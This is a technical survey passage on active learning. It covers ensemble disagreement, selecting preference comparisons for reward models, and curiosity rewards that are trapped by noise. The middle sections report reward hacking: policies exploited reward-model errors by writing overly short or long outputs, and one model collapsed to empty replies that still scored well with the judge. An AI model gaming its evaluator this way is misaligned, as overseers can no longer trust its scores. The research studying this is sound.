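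Discarding irrelevant candidates beforehand takes less computation than EPIG. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) first narrows the pool to examples that resemble the targets and can then apply EPIG. Bickford Smith and colleagues caution that such filters can remove useful data, because an unusual input may share features with a common one and so help to predict the common one's label. EPIG also relies on the same models and labels as BALD, so it can't correct errors in either.

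### Wrong labels and questions that models never learn

One false reply can cause a lasting error in the high-low game. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, but the teacher wrongly says that 0.5 is below it. Every remaining committee member now has a threshold above 0.5. The learner asks about 0.75, then 0.625, and so on, and each honest reply narrows the interval toward 0.5. After ten questions, the members agree to within a thousandth, but they are all wrong. An honest reply about 0.4 would contradict them all, but the learner never asks about 0.4 because the members agree on it. A random question would have a one in five chance of falling between 0.3 and 0.5, where an honest reply would reveal the error.

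Real datasets contain many questions that have no clear answer, and others that have an answer the model can't learn. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) studied both kinds in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. It compared eight active learning methods, including BALD and uncertainty sampling, with random selection, using five models and four datasets with pools of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. Each run started with 5 to 50 per cent of the pool labelled and added a further 10 per cent in each round. The labels were the datasets' existing answers.

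No method reliably beat random selection, and several did worse. Neither a larger starting set nor a dataset with only 20 possible answers changed this. On the standard dataset, VQA-2, using all of the training questions instead of half raised accuracy by only 2 per cent, which suggested that the problem lay in the data.

To find the cause, the researchers trained a model on the whole pool and recorded, at each pass through the data, the probability it gave to the correct answer. They then plotted each question by the average of this probability and how much it varied during training. Questions with a high, steady probability are easy to learn. Between 25 and 30 per cent of the questions had a low probability that hardly changed, so the model never learned them. The active learning methods chose many of these early and turned to easier questions only as fewer of them remained. Random selection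 chose each kind in proportion to its share of the pool.

Karamcheti and colleagues call these questions collective outliers because they form groups that differ from the rest of the data. Each of 100 hard questions sampled at random from VQA-2 and another dataset, GQA, belonged to an identifiable group. Some VQA-2 questions required reading text in the picture, such as the first word on a black car, and others required outside knowledge. Some GQA questions required several steps of reasoning, and others were underspecified, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several objects.

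These groups violate different conditions. The question about the shelf has several correct answers, so the single recorded label is partly arbitrary. The question about the word on the car has one correct answer, and the label is probably right, but a model that can't read will stay uncertain however many such labels it receives. BALD is designed to ignore noise, but it chose these questions too. As a substitute for an ensemble, the researchers randomly switched off parts of the network, and the model's predictions for these questions varied when they did.

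The researchers then removed questions from the pool, starting with those that had the lowest product of average probability and variation. With half of the pool gone, active learning needed between a half and a third as many labels as random selection to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller when they removed a quarter of the pool, and smaller still when they removed a tenth. This is good evidence that outliers caused much of the failure, although the hard questions made up only 25 to 30 per cent of the pool, so removing half must also have removed others. The map can be used to diagnose the failure but not to fix it, because drawing it requires the correct answer to every question in the pool, and active learning is meant to avoid collecting all those labels.

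Snijders, Kiela and Margatina found a similar pattern in text in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference* (2023). Their models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and the pool held 60,000 examples drawn equally from three datasets. No selection method consistently beat random selection. After they removed the hard-to-learn examples, accuracy on a fourth dataset rose from 75.6 to 77.8 per cent with entropy-based selection and from 74.3 to 75.8 with BALD, while it stayed at about 74 with random selection. It fell from 76.6 to 74.6 with a method that selects for variety. Repeated runs varied by one to three points, so the individual changes are weak evidence, but the uncertainty-based methods did improve, as the outlier explanation predicts.

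The hard examples also differed between datasets. In two, many had wrong labels or no clear answer. In the third, they more often required difficult inferences, such as working out dates from a long passage. Snijders and colleagues concluded that hard-to-learn data are not always harmful, so a filter that removes all of them will also remove some of the most useful training examples.

Other researchers have built the map into the selection rule. *Cartography Active Learning* (2021) looks for examples on the border between ambiguous and hard to learn, which earlier work had found informative and quick to label. *Smart Cuts* (2025) uses known hard-to-learn examples to guide selection when training a model to detect software vulnerabilities. This generally beat both random selection and ordinary active learning. Ordinary active learning also clearly beat random selection on that task, so its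 failure in visual question answering doesn't extend to every dataset.

### When models differ for other reasons, or fail to differ

Reward models can appear to disagree even when they make identical predictions. In the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, so one reward model may score a pair of replies 1 and 3 while another scores them 101 and 103. Both predict the same preference with the same confidence, but their scores for each reply differ by 100 points. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevented this with a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores, which keeps every model's scores centred near zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, uses the same penalty in its ensembles and notes that developers often overlook the problem.

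Models can also agree when they shouldn't. Eisenstein and colleagues examined how much the members of an ensemble share errors. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in the random seed, which set their initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that were faithful to an article.

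All 25 reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged when the researchers used one of them to pick the best of several outputs. That model gave its choice a high score. Reward models built on the same pretrained model scored the choice somewhat lower, and those built on other pretrained models scored it much lower. Reward models that shared a pretrained model therefore overrated the same outputs, and larger models did so as well. When two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time on the Reddit and conversation tasks.

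Ensembles of five reward models worked better than single reward models for picking outputs and for training a language model, and they worked best when each member had its own pretraining. But even these ensembles didn't prevent all reward hacking, in which the language model earns high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model. Models trained for faithfulness wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question, which is the third case in the table. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the pretraining seed but used the same human comparisons for every member, so a misleading pattern in those comparisons could affect all of them.

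These reward models are small by current standards, and later research has focused more on reducing the compute that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews some designs that attach several small output layers to one shared model, and others that give each member its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. One comparison in the review found adapters more effective against reward hacking. In both designs, the members normally start from the same pretrained model, so the 2023 results suggest they will share many errors.

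*RewardUQ* doesn't test different pretraining seeds, but it does count how often reward models are confidently wrong. It compares four methods:

- an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of one fixed language model;
- an ensemble of eight adapters;
- a single model run 20 times with random parts switched off;
- a single linear output layer with a Bayesian estimate of its uncertainty.

Each method gives every reply a score and a margin of error. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two replies don't overlap. The overall ranking rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

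score = CT / (A + 0.2 × (1 − A)) − CF / ((1 − A) + 0.2 × A).

A is the share of all comparisons that the model predicts correctly, CT is the share that are confident and correct, and CF is the share that are confident and wrong. If a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, and is confident on 60 of those 80 and on 8 of the 20 it gets wrong, its score is 0.71 − 0.22 = 0.49.

The Bayesian output layer scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training datasets. The underlying language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Starting from a model trained on about 26 million preference pairs helped most with the two methods that leave the language model fixed, since their uncertainty estimates depend on the features it supplies. Gains diminished as models grew, which *RewardUQ* attributes to greater overconfidence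 in larger models.

Calibration looked reasonable on average. If a calibrated model gives each preference in a set a probability of 0.7, people hold about 70 per cent of them. The average gap between predicted and actual rates was typically below 0.10, and the error in the upper and lower limits was typically below 0.04. The measure for the limits only penalises a limit that the actual rate crosses, so a model that always gave the range from 0 to 1 would have no error on it. The researchers also chose each method's settings partly for good calibration on a validation set, although they measured the final results on a different benchmark.

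An ensemble can be well calibrated on average even when its members share errors. If it gives a probability of 0.95 to each of 100 comparisons and is right about 95, it is perfectly calibrated, but its members may agree just as closely on the other five. A rule that selects comparisons by disagreement would then miss those five, while training a language model to maximise the ensemble's score would push it towards more errors like them. *RewardUQ* measured the uncertainty estimates without using them to select comparisons or train a language model, so a high rank there doesn't show that a method will select better comparisons.

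## Choosing preference comparisons for language models

Researchers test whether ensemble disagreement identifies informative comparisons by checking whether the reward model learns faster from comparisons selected by disagreement than from random ones. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) tested this with people comparing short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. From many sampled pairs of clips, the researchers requested labels for those on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. The results were mixed, and on some tasks random selection worked better.

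Developers of language models usually generate several responses to a prompt and choose two for comparison. Recent experiments of this kind have found anything from large gains to none. Part of the explanation is how much developers can learn from a single comparison.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose that the reward of a response is a weight w times one feature, such as how completely it answers the question. If two responses differ by d in this feature, their rewards differ by wd, and the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that a person prefers the first as

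p = 1 / (1 + e^(−wd)).

Let y be 1 if the person chooses the first response and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

and its slope with respect to w is (y − p)d. The slope measures how strongly the answer pulls the estimated weight up or down. At the true weight it averages zero, and statisticians call its variance the Fisher information. The variance of y is p(1 − p), so

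Fisher information = p(1 − p)d².

Information from separate comparisons adds up, and after many comparisons the variance of the estimated weight is about one divided by the total information. With a true weight of 1.1, the formula gives the following values.

| Feature difference, d | Probability of preferring the better response, p | p(1 − p) | Fisher information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
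| 2 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.999 | 0.0014 | 0.05 |

When only one feature matters, a comparison gives the most information if people would choose the better response about 92 per cent of the time. Near-ties look attractive because the factor p(1 − p) is largest for a tie, but two responses can tie only if they are almost the same in that feature, which makes d² tiny. A difference of 2 gives about 140 times as much information as a difference of 0.1. A very large difference also gives little information, because the answer is almost certain in advance.

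With several features, the Fisher information is a matrix whose entry for features i and j is p(1 − p)dᵢdⱼ. Suppose accuracy and brevity each have a weight of 1.1, and one response is more accurate by 2 while the other is briefer by 2. The advantages cancel, so p is one half. If one weight were already known, the comparison's information about the other would be ¼ × 2² = 1, nearly three times as much as for the clear comparison in the table. If each advantage were only 0.1, p would still be one half, but the information would be 0.0025.

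Even the tie between very different responses shows only how the two weights compare. The responses would still tie if both weights doubled, so the learner needs other comparisons to find the size of the weights.

Ensemble disagreement can distinguish these two ties, because models that weight accuracy and brevity differently will disagree about the very different responses and agree about the nearly identical ones.

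### Near-ties and ambiguous labels

Two theoretical papers appear to conflict over whether near-ties are worth labelling. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) treats pairs with small reward differences as informative. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) finds that ambiguous comparisons increase regret. Regret is the reward lost by picking the response the learned model ranks highest instead of the best one.

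Zhao and Jun assume that a linear reward model is correct, that no pair is an exact tie, and that each label is drawn independently with the probability the model gives. The learner chooses pairs from a fixed collection and has to predict the preferred response in every pair in that collection. A slight preference counts as much as a strong one, so near-ties need more labels, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the reward difference.

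In one example, each of d pairs tests a different weight. All the weights are 1 except for one, which has a small value ε. A method that always labels the pair with the widest margin of error spreads its labels almost evenly, and the number of labels it needs grows with d/ε². If a method instead stops labelling a pair once its preference is clear, the number grows with d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The pair that tests the small weight is nearly a tie because of that weight, not because its responses are similar. Its feature difference is 1, the same as for every other pair, so each label on it gives a Fisher information of about 0.25.

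Zhao and Jun's practical rule scores each pair by the margin of error of its estimated reward difference, minus the size of that difference. A pair estimated at 1 ± 0.6 scores −0.4 because its preference is already clear, while a pair estimated at 0.1 ± 0.3 scores 0.2.

They tested this rule on Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, using a linear reward model on top of a frozen language model. Reward models trained on the comparisons the rule selected predicted preferences more accurately than those trained on comparisons selected at random or by four other methods. The rule's reward models also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, although some confidence intervals included zero. Plain near-tie selection, which ignores the margin of error, did worse at first but caught up later.

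Near-tie selection did worst on an artificial set of 100 pairs. Forty of these were near-ties with small feature differences, all testing the same combination of features. The method used its labels on those forty, which left too little information about the other combinations to predict many easy pairs with confidence.

Luo and colleagues study a neural network that doesn't select the comparisons it learns from. Their bound on regret is proportional to E raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), where E is the squared error of the learned rewards and α rises from 0 to 1 as near-ties between the best response and its rivals become rarer. If E is 0.001, the bound falls from 0.1 towards 0.001 as α rises, ignoring constants. When the best response is well ahead, small errors in the rewards rarely change which response ranks first.

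To test the effect of ambiguity, Luo and colleagues simulated 16,384 training comparisons and replaced the preference probabilities for 10 to 80 per cent of them with random values between 0.4 and 0.6. Regret rose with the share replaced. But the procedure also replaced the probabilities for strong preferences, so a response that people would prefer 90 per cent of the time might get a probability of 0.45. In a natural near-tie, the probability is close to one half because the two responses have similar rewards. The experiment therefore shows that labels that don't reflect the reward cause harm, but it provides little evidence about natural near-ties.

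The two papers are compatible because their assumptions and goals differ. A near-tie is worth labelling if the responses differ in ways that the reward model has not yet learned to weigh, and if the label reflects a real preference. Zhao and Jun assume that labels reflect real preferences, and the experiment by Luo and colleagues removes that assumption. Zhao and Jun also count putting two nearly equal responses in the wrong order as a full error, although it adds little regret.

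In Zhao and Jun's theory, the learner can also ask about the same pair repeatedly and get a fresh answer each time. But in the Anthropic dataset, each pair has one fixed label, so asking again can't correct a mistake.

### Experiments that report gains

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports a tenfold reduction in the labels needed. The researchers trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which response in each pair would be preferred. The researchers then requested a label for the pair whose predicted probability varied most across the ensemble.

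One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the most variation was "positive" and "Neutral.", and the pair with the least was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." Identical options score highest under volume removal but zero under this rule.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched a standard one that used 200,000. However, the standard method collected all its comparisons before training, while the new one updated the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from both continual updating and selection. A fairer control also updates continually but picks two of the 16 responses at random. Asghari and colleagues report that selection improved on this control too, but they show the difference only as a gap between two curves. They also project a thousandfold reduction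 at a million labels by extrapolating the curves.

A larger reward model simulated a person labeling the pairs, drawing each answer with the Bradley–Terry probability. The same reward model then scored the trained language model. This simulated person never misreads a long response or guesses when a question is too technical. The result is good evidence that choosing pairs by disagreement yields informative comparisons when the evaluator answers as the learner assumes.

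In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules. They collected responses from 30 language models in 12 families and used another language model as the judge. They used each rule's comparisons to train a reward model and, separately, to train a language model with 8 billion parameters by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows the gains in benchmark scores over the starting model, where 1 is a perfect score.

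| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain for the language model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax: the widest range of plausible preference probabilities | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DeltaUCB: the largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS: a probable best response against a probable worst one | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaQwen: always the same large model against the same small one | 0.137 | 0.100 |

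Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model as significant. By that standard, selection by uncertainty alone (InfoMax) was worse than random for the language model and no different for the reward model. DeltaUCB and DRTS, which use uncertainty to look for large gaps in quality, were clearly better than random for both models. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these two methods outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones.

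According to the researchers, a large gap in quality gives a clearer training signal than a choice between two similarly strong answers. This fits the Fisher information of a single comparison, which is much higher for a difference of 2 than for one of 0.1. But large gaps aren't enough. DeltaQwen always compares the same two models and treats the larger one's response as better, so it needs no labels. It did best for the language model but far worse than random selection for the reward model, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. The advantage over random selection also depends on the training method. Random selection did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, though only on large datasets.

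### "Random Is Hard to Beat"

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent benefit from active selection. They trained four models with roughly 1.7 to 7 billion parameters (Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B) on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with 10,000 examples for each task. They used an online form of DPO, in which the model in training writes the responses and a judge labels them. The judges were DeBERTa (a weak reward model), Skywork (a stronger one), Beaver (a reward model for safety) and three sizes of GPT-5.

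DPO implies a reward for every response, proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability of writing it and the starting model's. The active rule first kept the prompts for which the model's responses had the highest entropy, then chose the pairs from these with the largest difference in implied reward. This selected uncertain prompts but clear-cut pairs, so the experiment doesn't test near-tie selection or ensemble disagreement.

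Oh and colleagues measured the win rate (how often the judge preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's) and the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. They tested 27 combinations of task, judge and model, with three runs of each. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations, including all those with a GPT-5 model as the judge, and active selection had the higher rate in the other 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Active selection took about 181 seconds for each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model, 20.2 times as long as random selection, which took about 9 seconds.

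| Task, judge and model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85% | 66% | +0.5 points | +0.7 points |
| Instructions, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 49% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 55% | 76% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Gemma-2B | 79% | 97% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
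| Instructions, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53% | 56% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 81% | 44% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

Active selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task. With Beaver or DeBERTa as the judge, random selection greatly reduced accuracy on average, while active selection barely reduced it. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may make fragile training more stable, but the evidence is thin. With Beaver, the accuracy changes under random selection had a standard deviation of 15.9 points, which is about what one collapsed run out of three would produce. The last two rows of the table also show similar losses with active selection, including one case where random selection had none.

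The collapses are clear examples of evaluator failure. When Gemma-2B was trained with Beaver as the judge, its average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70 per cent. An empty response is harmless but useless. After training with DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B answered a question about what naphthalene does with a remark about a rigged election.

DeltaUCB and DRTS also favour pairs with large predicted differences, yet they produced large gains. One likely reason is that Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's response with a much weaker model's. All of the responses in the other experiment came from a single small model, which probably left fewer real differences in quality to find. Oh and colleagues similarly suggest that a model's own responses are already relevant and varied enough for it to learn well from random pairs. They tested only one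 active rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, and they leave open whether the result holds for much larger models.

None of these experiments measured whether people make more mistakes on selected pairs than on random ones. Most used simulated people or AI judges, and the human labels in the Anthropic dataset were collected before any pairs were selected. AI judges may also be unreliable on difficult pairs. Some developers send uncertain pairs to a stronger judge, as in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025). A direct test would have the same people label selected and random pairs twice, to see whether their answers change more often than the reward model predicts, and whether this happens mainly on the selected pairs.

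### Rewarding a policy for reaching disagreement

Developers can also reward a policy, the model that decides what an agent does, for reaching cases where reward models disagree. Liang and colleagues introduced this idea in 2022 with a method called RUNE. In its simplest form,

total reward = average predicted reward + λ × disagreement,

where λ sets the weight of the bonus. Suppose five reward models all give one movement a score of 5, and give another movement scores of 1, 3, 4, 5 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, but the second set has a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 1, the totals are 5 and 6, so the policy learns to make the movement with the lower average. People then compare clips of that movement with others, and their answers should show which reward models were right.

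*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to a simulated robot arm that plans ahead. Its planner adds bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, about how the arm and objects will move, and about the long-term value of a position. A separate rule chooses comparisons with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. On ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, success averaged 76.1 per cent over training. It averaged 60.8 per cent with RUNE, which doesn't plan ahead, and 62.6 per cent with the same planner without the bonuses or the selection rule.

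The bonus for reward uncertainty contributed little of this gain. Removing only that bonus reduced average success from 76.1 to 75.5 per cent, a difference too small to be evidence of a benefit with five runs per task. Success at opening a drawer fell from 78 to 68 per cent, but success at opening a door rose from 71 to 85. Removing only the bonus for uncertainty about movement reduced the average to 69.8 per cent, and removing only the rule for choosing comparisons reduced it to 69.3. The choice of comparisons mattered even more on some tasks. Average success at opening a door was only 0.1 per cent when the researchers chose comparisons by the entropy of the predicted answer, which favours near-ties.

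Some methods for language models use similar bonuses to favour responses whose reward might be high. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out that the existing regret bounds for these methods grow exponentially with some of the model's parameters, so they allow very inefficient exploration. It proposes a different way of sampling responses, with a regret bound that grows only polynomially.

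Nabail and colleagues simulated every preference label from the task's true reward, so strange movements were as easy to judge as familiar ones. A person may have no idea which of two strange movements is closer to opening a drawer. The policy would still earn the bonus for making them, because the bonus depends on the reward models' disagreement and not on whether anyone can tell which movement is better.

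## Curiosity-driven exploration and unpredictable noise

When the evaluator is an agent's own prediction model, the environment supplies the answers by showing what happens next. But if what happens next is random, the model learns nothing from seeing it.

### Why prediction error rewards noise

As a formula, the prediction-error reward from the first section is

reward = ‖o′ − f(o, a)‖.

Here o is the agent's current observation, a is its action, o′ is the next observation, and f(o, a) is the model's prediction of o′. The double bars stand for the distance between o′ and f(o, a), which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences.

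In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) tested this reward in a grid of 900 cells, each with a screen of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell in the left half of the grid always shows the same picture, while each cell in the right half shows a new random picture on every visit. The model can learn the pictures on the left, so its error there can fall to zero. On the right, its best prediction for every pixel is a value halfway between black and white. Each pixel is then off by 0.5, so the total error, √(200 × 0.5²), stays at about 7.07 however long the model trains.

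The agent therefore stops earning reward for the pictures it has learned but keeps earning it for the noise. By step 15,000 of 35,000, it was spending almost no time in the learnable half, and its final predictions there were no better than those of an untrained model.

Hou and colleagues distinguish noise that is always present, like a television left on, from noise that the agent can switch on, as if it held the remote control. A method can try to avoid the first kind by ignoring everything the agent doesn't affect. That approach fails for the second kind, because the agent's own action causes the noise. The agent may also be able to produce this noise anywhere, without first having to find a source of it.

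In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) noted that an agent rewarded for prediction errors, as in an earlier design, would concentrate on the inherently unpredictable parts of its environment. He proposed adding a second network, the confidence module, that learns to predict the size of the model's error. Both networks train after each observation, and the reward is the resulting fall in predicted error. The predicted error for static on a screen is high but stays about the same, so static soon produces no reward. In a simulated world with 100 states, some of which reacted randomly, the model's error fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

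*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) gives an example in which every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box contains white noise. An agent rewarded for prediction errors has a reason to open both, while one rewarded for improving its predictions learns to open only the red boxes. *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements* (Schmidhuber, 2005) notes that a pattern too complex for the model can trap an error-rewarded agent just as noise does.

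### Features tied to the agent's actions

Later researchers returned to prediction error and tried to filter out the noise. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues trained a network to look at two consecutive observations and work out which action the agent had taken between them. The features φ that this network learns replace the raw image in the reward:

reward = ‖φ(o′) − φ̂(o, a)‖²,

where φ̂(o, a) is the model's prediction of the next features. The premise is that static on a television the agent can't control gives no clue about its action, so the features will leave it out.

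This method fails when the agent has the remote control. If pressing a button fills the screen with static, the static shows which action the agent took, so learning action-based features tends to preserve it. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, gave agents an action-triggered source of noise in three tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. Agents using action-based features completed almost none of the tasks.

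These features can also fail when nobody has added any noise. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, studied an agent that has to cross a chain of rooms but sees only a small area in front of it. Turning reveals things that weren't in its previous view, so the model can't predict them. Turns are also easy to identify from two consecutive views, which encourages the features to keep the visible layout. The agent therefore keeps earning rewards for turning and spends less time moving forward. With two to four rooms it could still reach the goal, but with six it did barely better than an agent with no curiosity reward. Some of this uncertainty is reducible, since a model that remembered earlier views could predict what the agent would see when it turned back.

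### Random network distillation

Random network distillation avoids predicting the future altogether. It uses a network h with fixed random weights and trains a second network, ĥ, to copy its output:

reward = ‖ĥ(o′) − h(o′)‖².

The output of h depends only on the observation, so ĥ can always learn it. A large error should therefore mean that the agent has seen few observations like this one. The method rewards novelty, on the assumption that any source becomes less novel as the agent keeps observing it.

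This method fails when the noise keeps producing images that look new. Bhaskara and Wang showed this by changing only the input to the two networks. When the input was the agent's position in the grid, which has 900 possible values, the world model's final error on the learnable pictures was 2.22, slightly better than the 2.35 from random movement. When the input was the picture on the screen, the error was 6.84, almost as bad as the 7.11 from rewarding prediction error.

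This may explain why earlier tests found the method resistant to noise. In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with a photograph from a large collection. They found that the photographs trapped agents using random network distillation, and suggest that the method remains vulnerable when a trap contains many new states.

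### Ensemble variance

Pathak and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2019. They trained several prediction models and rewarded the variance of their predictions:

reward = variance of f₁(o, a), f₂(o, a), and so on.

Models in an ensemble should disagree only where they lack data. For random static, they should all come to predict the same average image, so the reward for disagreement disappears even though the prediction error remains.

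The models' predictions converge only after they have seen enough noise. Suppose each model has its own sample of n frames and predicts the average value of a random black or white pixel. Its prediction is typically off by about 0.5/√n, which is 0.16 after 10 frames and 0.016 after 1,000. Until the predictions converge, the agent earns a reward for watching the static. Training several models also takes more compute than training one.

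In the experiments by Joseph and colleagues, ensembles were the only methods that kept completing the three MiniGrid tasks with noise. They were less reliable when a simulated four-legged robot had to explore a maze. Plain ensemble variance covered less of that maze with noise than without it, although it still did better than random network distillation or action-based features. A variant proposed in the same paper kept nearly all of its coverage. Its reward for each step of a planned route is

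reward = log(disagreement + estimated noise − overlap),

where the overlap is the part of the disagreement that earlier steps on the route already account for. An agent can therefore not collect the full reward again and again for the same gap in its knowledge. Removing the overlap term slowed learning in the maze without noise, while the estimated-noise term made no clear difference there.

### Subtracting predicted noise

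Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a single model to predict both the next observation and how far off that prediction is likely to be. The reward is the squared error minus the predicted variance, averaged over the pixels:

reward = average of [ (o′ − ô)² − η σ̂² ].

Here ô is the predicted value of a pixel, σ̂² is its predicted variance, and η sets how much of that variance to subtract. If η is 1 and the model correctly predicts the variance of the static, the static produces no reward on average.

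This works only if σ̂² measures noise and not ignorance. For each pixel, the model learns σ̂² by minimising

(o′ − ô)² / (2σ̂²) + (λ/2) log σ̂²,

where λ is a weight. With λ = 1, the minimum is where σ̂² equals the average squared error, whatever its cause. A model that has yet to learn a predictable transition can therefore put its mistakes down to noise, and the reward for learning that transition disappears. The method depends on the variance estimate lagging behind for transitions that the model could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation of noise from ignorance, and that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which are where a curious agent needs to go.

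The method nevertheless did well in the researchers' own tests. In MiniGrid, action-triggered noise barely affected it but greatly reduced the number of states visited by an agent rewarded for plain prediction error. In Mario and Space Invaders, it beat every other method when there was noise. The researchers set η to 2 in those games, so noise whose variance was predicted correctly earned a negative reward on average. Without noise, random network distillation and action-based features did better.

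### Learning progress

Rewarding a fall in error requires no separate estimate of the noise, but a careless measure of that fall can still reward noise. The simplest version trains the model on an observation and then measures how much its error on that same observation has fallen. Training on a random picture moves the prediction towards that picture, so the error falls even though the picture will never return. When Bhaskara and Wang tested this reward in their grid, the final error on the learnable pictures was 2.94, much lower than when they rewarded plain prediction error but higher than with random movement.

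Bhaskara and Wang replace the single measurement with a learned baseline:

reward = current error − predicted remaining error.

A small network called the critic predicts the remaining error from errors measured just after each training step. Predicting the size of an error is easier than predicting 200 pixels, so the critic learns faster than the world model. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy cells was within 5 per cent of the true value of 7.07. With this reward, the final error on the learnable pictures fell to 1.86, compared with 1.74 for an agent that knew the true noise level from the start.

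Blad and colleagues look for progress in the model's parameters instead of its errors. Each observation has a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change it would make to each parameter. Learnable patterns keep pushing parameters the same way, whereas the pushes from random observations tend to cancel out. The score is

score = (1/√d) × Σ |gᵢ mᵢ / sᵢ|,

where d is the number of parameters, gᵢ is the gradient for parameter i, mᵢ is the recent average of that gradient, and sᵢ is a scaling factor. When the researchers used this score with the action-based features from the turning example, the agent could still cross six rooms. They argue that parameters can also reveal learning while the error is temporarily flat, but their experiments don't test this.

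An agent rewarded for learning progress can still learn things that don't matter, and better measurement can't fix this. A television that repeats a long recording is predictable in principle, so a model can keep improving as it memorises the frames. Blad and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't separate memorisation from learning that helps with the task. Rewarding learning progress can steer an agent away from questions that the evaluator can't answer, but not from irrelevant ones.

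### How Learning Progress Monitoring works

Hou and colleagues propose Learning Progress Monitoring, which measures progress with two networks. A dynamics model predicts the next observation, and an error model predicts how large an error the previous version of the dynamics model would have made.

1. The agent acts, and the dynamics model f predicts the next observation. The agent records the logarithm of the mean squared error.
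2. It stores this number, together with the observation and the action, in a queue of fixed size that drops the oldest entries.
3. After every N steps, both networks train. The dynamics model trains on past transitions, and the error model g trains on the queue, whose errors all come from before this update.
4. At each new observation, the reward is the predicted old error minus the actual new one:

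reward = g(o, a) − log MSE(o′, f(o, a)).

The reward is zero until the queue is full.

Suppose the error model predicts a mean squared error of 0.4 for a learnable transition, and the updated dynamics model makes an error of only 0.1. The reward is log 0.4 − log 0.1, or about 1.39. For static, the old and new errors might both average 0.25. A single frame may produce an error of 0.2 or 0.3, giving a reward of 0.22 or −0.18, but these fluctuations largely cancel out. The new error comes from an observation the model hasn't yet trained on, so the method avoids the false progress of the one-step reward. The reward depends only on the ratio of the errors, so halving a tiny error gives the same reward as halving a large one.

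### Whether the reward is monotone in information gain

Hou and colleagues connect their reward to information gain, which here is the amount that the data D change the learner's beliefs about the model's parameters θ. They assume that the probability of the data depends on the parameters only through the mean squared error:

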